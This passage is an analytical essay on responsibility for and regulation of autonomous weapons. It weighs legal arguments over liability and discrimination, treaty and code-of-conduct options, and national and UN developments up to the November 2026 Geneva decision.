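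Marchant and colleagues say they take no side on whether Sparrow is right. They suggest that a court might hold a civilian programmer liable if the programmer wrote no code to recognise a white flag and the robot then shot a surrendering soldier. They also borrow a case from the military writer P. W. Singer, in which a bartender points his fingers like a gun at a customer to scare away his hiccups, and a sentry robot mistakes the gesture for a threat and shoots the bartender. It is hard to say that anyone should have written a rule for this situation, so such accidents trouble people who believe that careful programming is enough.

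Human Rights Watch adds the manufacturer to Sparrow's list of those who cannot fairly be blamed, and argues that without a fair defendant, the law can neither deter crimes nor give victims justice. Schmitt says it is false that no one can fairly be blamed, because people decide how to program a robot and where to send it. An operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by using a robot that cannot tell civilians from fighters in a place where the two mix. Commanders are also liable if they order the attack, or know of it and do nothing.

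That would cover an army that knew its robot was wrong about two men in three. It does not cover a case where the robot has passed realistic tests and the commander has used it within its limits, but it still kills the guard. A criminal court might then find nobody guilty, but that can also happen when a missile loses its guidance or a soldier makes a reasonable mistake. Much depends on whether the robot's error is more like a malfunction, which people accept may be nobody's crime, or a decision, for which they expect someone to be held responsible.

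### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt's main objection is that Human Rights Watch confuses weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. A rifle is lawful, though a soldier who shoots a civilian with it commits a crime. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if, given its intended use, its users could never aim it at lawful targets alone. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to use lawfully against cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an army could lawfully send a robot that cannot recognise civilians to attack tanks in a remote desert, as long as it could keep the robot there.

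Schmitt is right about the law, and his point refutes the claim that every fully autonomous weapon must be unlawful. It matters less for the wars Human Rights Watch had in mind, because the countries likely to field such weapons first had mostly been fighting insurgents who wore no uniforms and lived among civilians. Schmitt accepts that a robot designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell fighters from civilians. So for the street with the tea stall, he and Human Rights Watch apply the same test but disagree about whether a machine could pass it.

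Human Rights Watch thought robots could not reliably tell fighters from civilians, because identifying a fighter often means understanding his intentions. Its example is a frightened mother running towards two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would understand the scene, but a robot might detect only someone running and two armed figures. Schmitt replies that pilots already fire at aircraft too far away to see, and that looking closely does not always help. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them visually, but misidentified them and shot them down. Schmitt's second point is stronger, because identifying a distant aircraft is a poor comparison for identifying a stranger in a crowd.

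The two sides also disagree about the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Human Rights Watch wants weapons reviewers to apply it to autonomous weapons. Schmitt considers it a last resort that rarely matters now that treaties and custom cover so much.

AI models in 2026 can often recognise a toy gun in a picture and explain what the people around it seem to be doing, so it is no longer safe to assume that a machine would see only armed figures. But a model that is usually right may still be wrong too often to use in a town where very few armed men are fighters. Schmitt's distinction between weapons and their uses does not depend on the technology, but his confidence that the law protects civilians well enough relies on commanders knowing what their robots can do.

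Recent scholarship has turned to how much control people should keep over armed robots, often under the name "meaningful human control". Lucy Suchman's chapter "Il/legal War", in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), extends the idea from military operations to democratic governance, a broader concern than whether a robot can obey the rules in a single attack. Other chapters, including Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan's study of India, examine how films, fiction and national narratives shape ideas about these weapons.

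## Proposals for governing new weapons and what governments have done since

Neither the publisher's page for O'Meara's book nor the free extract lists the recommendations he makes in chapter 6. The 2011 article he wrote with Marchant and others lists options, but only for armed robots. Marchant and colleagues do not choose among them, but they expect codes and other soft law to come first because binding treaties may not be feasible in the short term.

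### Binding treaties

A treaty could prohibit states from acquiring, developing, testing, deploying, transferring or using armed robots. Marchant and colleagues call these options a menu and illustrate them with weapons that states had already restricted. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits almost everything a state might do with anti-personnel mines. A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and trade but lets states develop and stockpile them. An inter-American convention is milder, requiring only that members report their imports and exports of heavy weapons every year and give notice within 90 days of adding such weapons to their forces.

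Each state decides whether to join a treaty, and those that join can later leave. When the group wrote, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on nuclear explosions still needed ratification by nine countries, including the United States. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, willing or not, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its resolutions. Treaties apply to terrorists only indirectly, through the domestic laws of the states that join them.

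Treaties are easiest to verify when they ban objects that inspectors can count. The Biological Weapons Convention instead bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory plans to do with them. Marchant and colleagues warn that limits of this kind are exceptionally hard to verify without highly intrusive inspections. Limits on armed robots would present the same difficulty, since a ship's crew can change how much Aegis does on its own by switching modes.

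In September 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to campaign for a treaty. They wanted it to keep military robots out of space and nuclear weapons off all robots. Marchant and colleagues thought the committee was too small to have started anything yet, but pointed out that campaigners had led the effort to ban landmines.

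The group also considered using the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its rules are in separate protocols on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so its members could write another for robots. Marchant and colleagues suggest that advocates' best argument would be that robots cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. That is an odd choice, given Schmitt's point that autonomy hardly affects the rule against such harm. The convention's full title also mentions indiscriminate effects, which are much closer to what critics of armed robots fear.

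### Codes, meetings and voluntary limits

A ministry, a company or a professional society can draft a code of conduct without negotiating with a foreign government, and can revise it whenever the technology changes. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had updated its guidelines six times by the time of the article.

Marchant and colleagues' best example comes from genetic engineering. In 1975, scientists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned them into more binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, and scientists around the world largely complied. A defence ministry could put similar conditions in its contracts with robot makers, but it wants the weapons, whereas the institutes had no stake in the dangerous experiments.

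Most codes of conduct have no inspectors, so compliance depends on conscience, reputation and sometimes an employer. Marchant and colleagues also worry about competition between codes, as in synthetic biology, which had three at once, one from the US government and two from industry groups, and none had authority over the others. They suspect that the main benefit of a code is the discussion that goes into writing it.

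Officials from different countries can also coordinate their policies without signing a treaty. In the Australia Group, 41 countries agree on a list of materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and each country controls exports of those items under its own law. No member has a legal obligation to the others, so the arrangement depends on good faith. A similar arrangement would be harder to set up for robots, because their cameras, chips and motors are also in ordinary consumer goods.

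Governments can take smaller steps to build confidence, alone or together. Marchant and colleagues suggest a limited moratorium on deployment, an international conference, or an exchange of technical information about how states might verify a future agreement. A government can start a moratorium without waiting for its rivals, but it can also easily end it.

The last option in the article is a framework convention, a treaty with few obligations at first. States agree to meet every year, perhaps set up a small secretariat, and settle how they will add stricter protocols, which each state can accept or refuse. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began this way, and the Montreal Protocol later strengthened it. The hope is that reluctant states will join because the treaty requires little of them, and will come to trust one another later, but the stricter protocols may never arrive. Ozone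 was also a special case, because no country expected the chemicals it was giving up to help it win a war.

### A ban or gradual rules?

Marchant and colleagues close with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People at first know too little about a new technology's risks to justify limits, and by the time they know enough, the technology is too well established to restrain. The group believed lethal robots were still in the short period between these two stages. Supporters and opponents of a ban have mostly agreed that time is short but disagreed about how to use it.

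Human Rights Watch asked for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the more cautious request that each state suspend testing, production and use until governments had agreed on an international framework.

Some arguments for banning autonomous weapons have lasted better than others. Any improvement in AI can weaken the prediction that machines will never tell civilians from fighters well enough. The moral objection, that a decision to kill needs a person who understands it and can answer for it, applies however accurate the machine is. Others argue for a ban as a precaution. They accept that some autonomous weapons might be lawful and useful, but think nobody should field them to find out. They can point to the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before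 any army had deployed such a weapon.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) were among those who argued against a ban, in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman are American law professors, and Daniel Reisner once headed the Israeli military's international law department. Their main objection is that armies will reach autonomy in small steps, none of which is an obvious place for a prohibition. A robot might at first alert a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. A later version might shoot unless the soldier stops it, and a still later one might request permission only when its estimate of civilian harm exceeds a set level. An engineer who can build a weapon with a human override can probably also remove the override by reprogramming it, and an outside observer would see no difference.

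Anderson and colleagues conclude that a ban would be easy to evade, would reward the states that evaded it, and would sacrifice weapons that might spare civilians. They cite the 2011 war in Libya, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow and could not stay overhead long enough to hit moving vehicles accurately in a city, and commanders asked for armed drones. But those drones had human operators, so the episode is better evidence for using aircraft that can wait and watch than for letting aircraft choose targets.

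Blurred boundaries are a much less serious objection to a treaty than the difficulty of checking compliance. Anderson and colleagues themselves borrow the 2012 US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If Pentagon officials can use that definition to decide which weapons need special approval, diplomats could put it in a treaty. Compliance would be harder to check because a foreign inspector, unlike a Pentagon official, probably couldn't inspect the software of an American weapon.

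Anderson and colleagues propose work at three levels. States would eventually adopt an international instrument confirming that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that every new weapon needs a legal review. It could also specify what commanders must know before using an autonomous weapon, or require a kill switch or minimum sensor standards. Meanwhile, each country would publish its general policy while keeping many details secret, and arms manufacturers and armed forces would work out tests and operating procedures, with lawyers involved from the start of a design. The international rules would grow out of informal discussion and shared practice, because states that begin formal negotiations too early tend to get stuck in rigid positions. One model is the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber warfare.

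This plan can start without a treaty and leaves room for changes in technology, but compliance would still be hard to verify. A state could remove a required kill switch as secretly as it could remove the human override in defiance of a ban. Anderson and colleagues reply, in effect, that states are more likely to follow rules that codify what they already do. That is plausible, but such rules would forbid very little that a major military power wanted to do. By the time states' practices converge, the technology may also be too established to restrain, which is the problem Collingridge warned about.

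A ban could cover only some autonomous weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), CNAS, a Washington think tank, called an absolute ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but few campaigners had asked for one. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and regulating the rest. A ban on targeting people would still allow Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. That removes one military objection, though compliance would still be hard to verify.

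### National policy and political declarations

The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The new version kept the 2012 rules requiring "appropriate" human judgment and approval by senior officials. It exempted from that approval human-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking equipment. It also required AI in autonomous weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the senior officials' approval but not the legal review.

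The directive belongs to the national level of Anderson and colleagues' plan, and they had praised the 2012 version as a step in that direction. It is also a modest confidence-building measure, because the department published it and other governments can read what the United States intends. However, those governments cannot check whether the United States follows the directive, and the word "appropriate" leaves the department plenty of freedom.

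In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it pledge, among other things, to review the legality of weapons, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

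Governments have also issued declarations at a separate series of international summits on military AI. China and the United States both supported the declaration from the first summit, at The Hague in 2023. China did not support the one from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

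These declarations are codes of conduct for governments, and they share the faults that Marchant and colleagues found in other codes. No inspectors enforce them, and neither series has authority over the other. They were quick to write, as the group expected, but a government could decline the next one just as quickly.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first extensive discussion of autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must review new weapons. The principles include most of what Anderson and colleagues wanted, at minimum, from an international instrument, although they are not binding.

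The CCW's members met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, wrote beforehand that they would consider what could form the basis of a future instrument. According to the Guardian's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), more than 100 states had been pressing for new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from the United States as well as Russia.

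The members agreed early on 21 November to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that its legal force remains undecided. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Under the mandate, the experts are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, so any member can block the text.

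Observers disagreed about whether this was progress. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Science Diplomat, in its headline, called the same decision an advance. After thirteen years of discussion, the decision was a defeat compared with what most members wanted, but a small step forward from the previous mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument.

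Of the options in the 2011 article, the decision is most like the early stage of a framework convention, in which states commit to a process and leave the obligations for later. It is weaker than a framework convention because no state has yet signed a new agreement, but it could still lead to a binding protocol to the CCW if every member consented. The American proposal was closer to the slow convergence that Anderson and colleagues favoured, though their plan leaves room for a binding instrument at the end.

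According to Foulkes (2026) in *Killer robots*, humanitarian groups warned at the time that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy. Another obstacle in Geneva was that powerful states refused to negotiate a treaty, although many governments had been ready to do so. Marchant and colleagues had identified the weakness of relying on states' consent fifteen years earlier.

Supporters of a treaty could pursue one outside the CCW. Bode et al. (2023) had argued that much would depend on whether some group of states was ready to lead such a process, as others had done for earlier weapons bans. The group would not need Russia's permission, though Russia would probably not sign the resulting treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty came out of a process like this, and the United States, Russia and China had not joined it when Marchant and colleagues wrote.

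### An American command for autonomous warfare

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was reorganising its forces to make more use of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported on plans for a new command that would unite the military's drone efforts. A memo dated 30 November set a goal for the command to begin operations by 1 October 2027.

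The command is a way of organising forces and matches none of the treaty or soft-law options. It is closest to the third level of Anderson and colleagues' plan, where armed forces write their own procedures for using autonomous weapons. A single command might apply one set of rules more consistently than several separate programmes. It would also give the weapons a powerful institutional supporter. If both timetables hold, the command will have been operating for about a year when the experts in Geneva finish their text.
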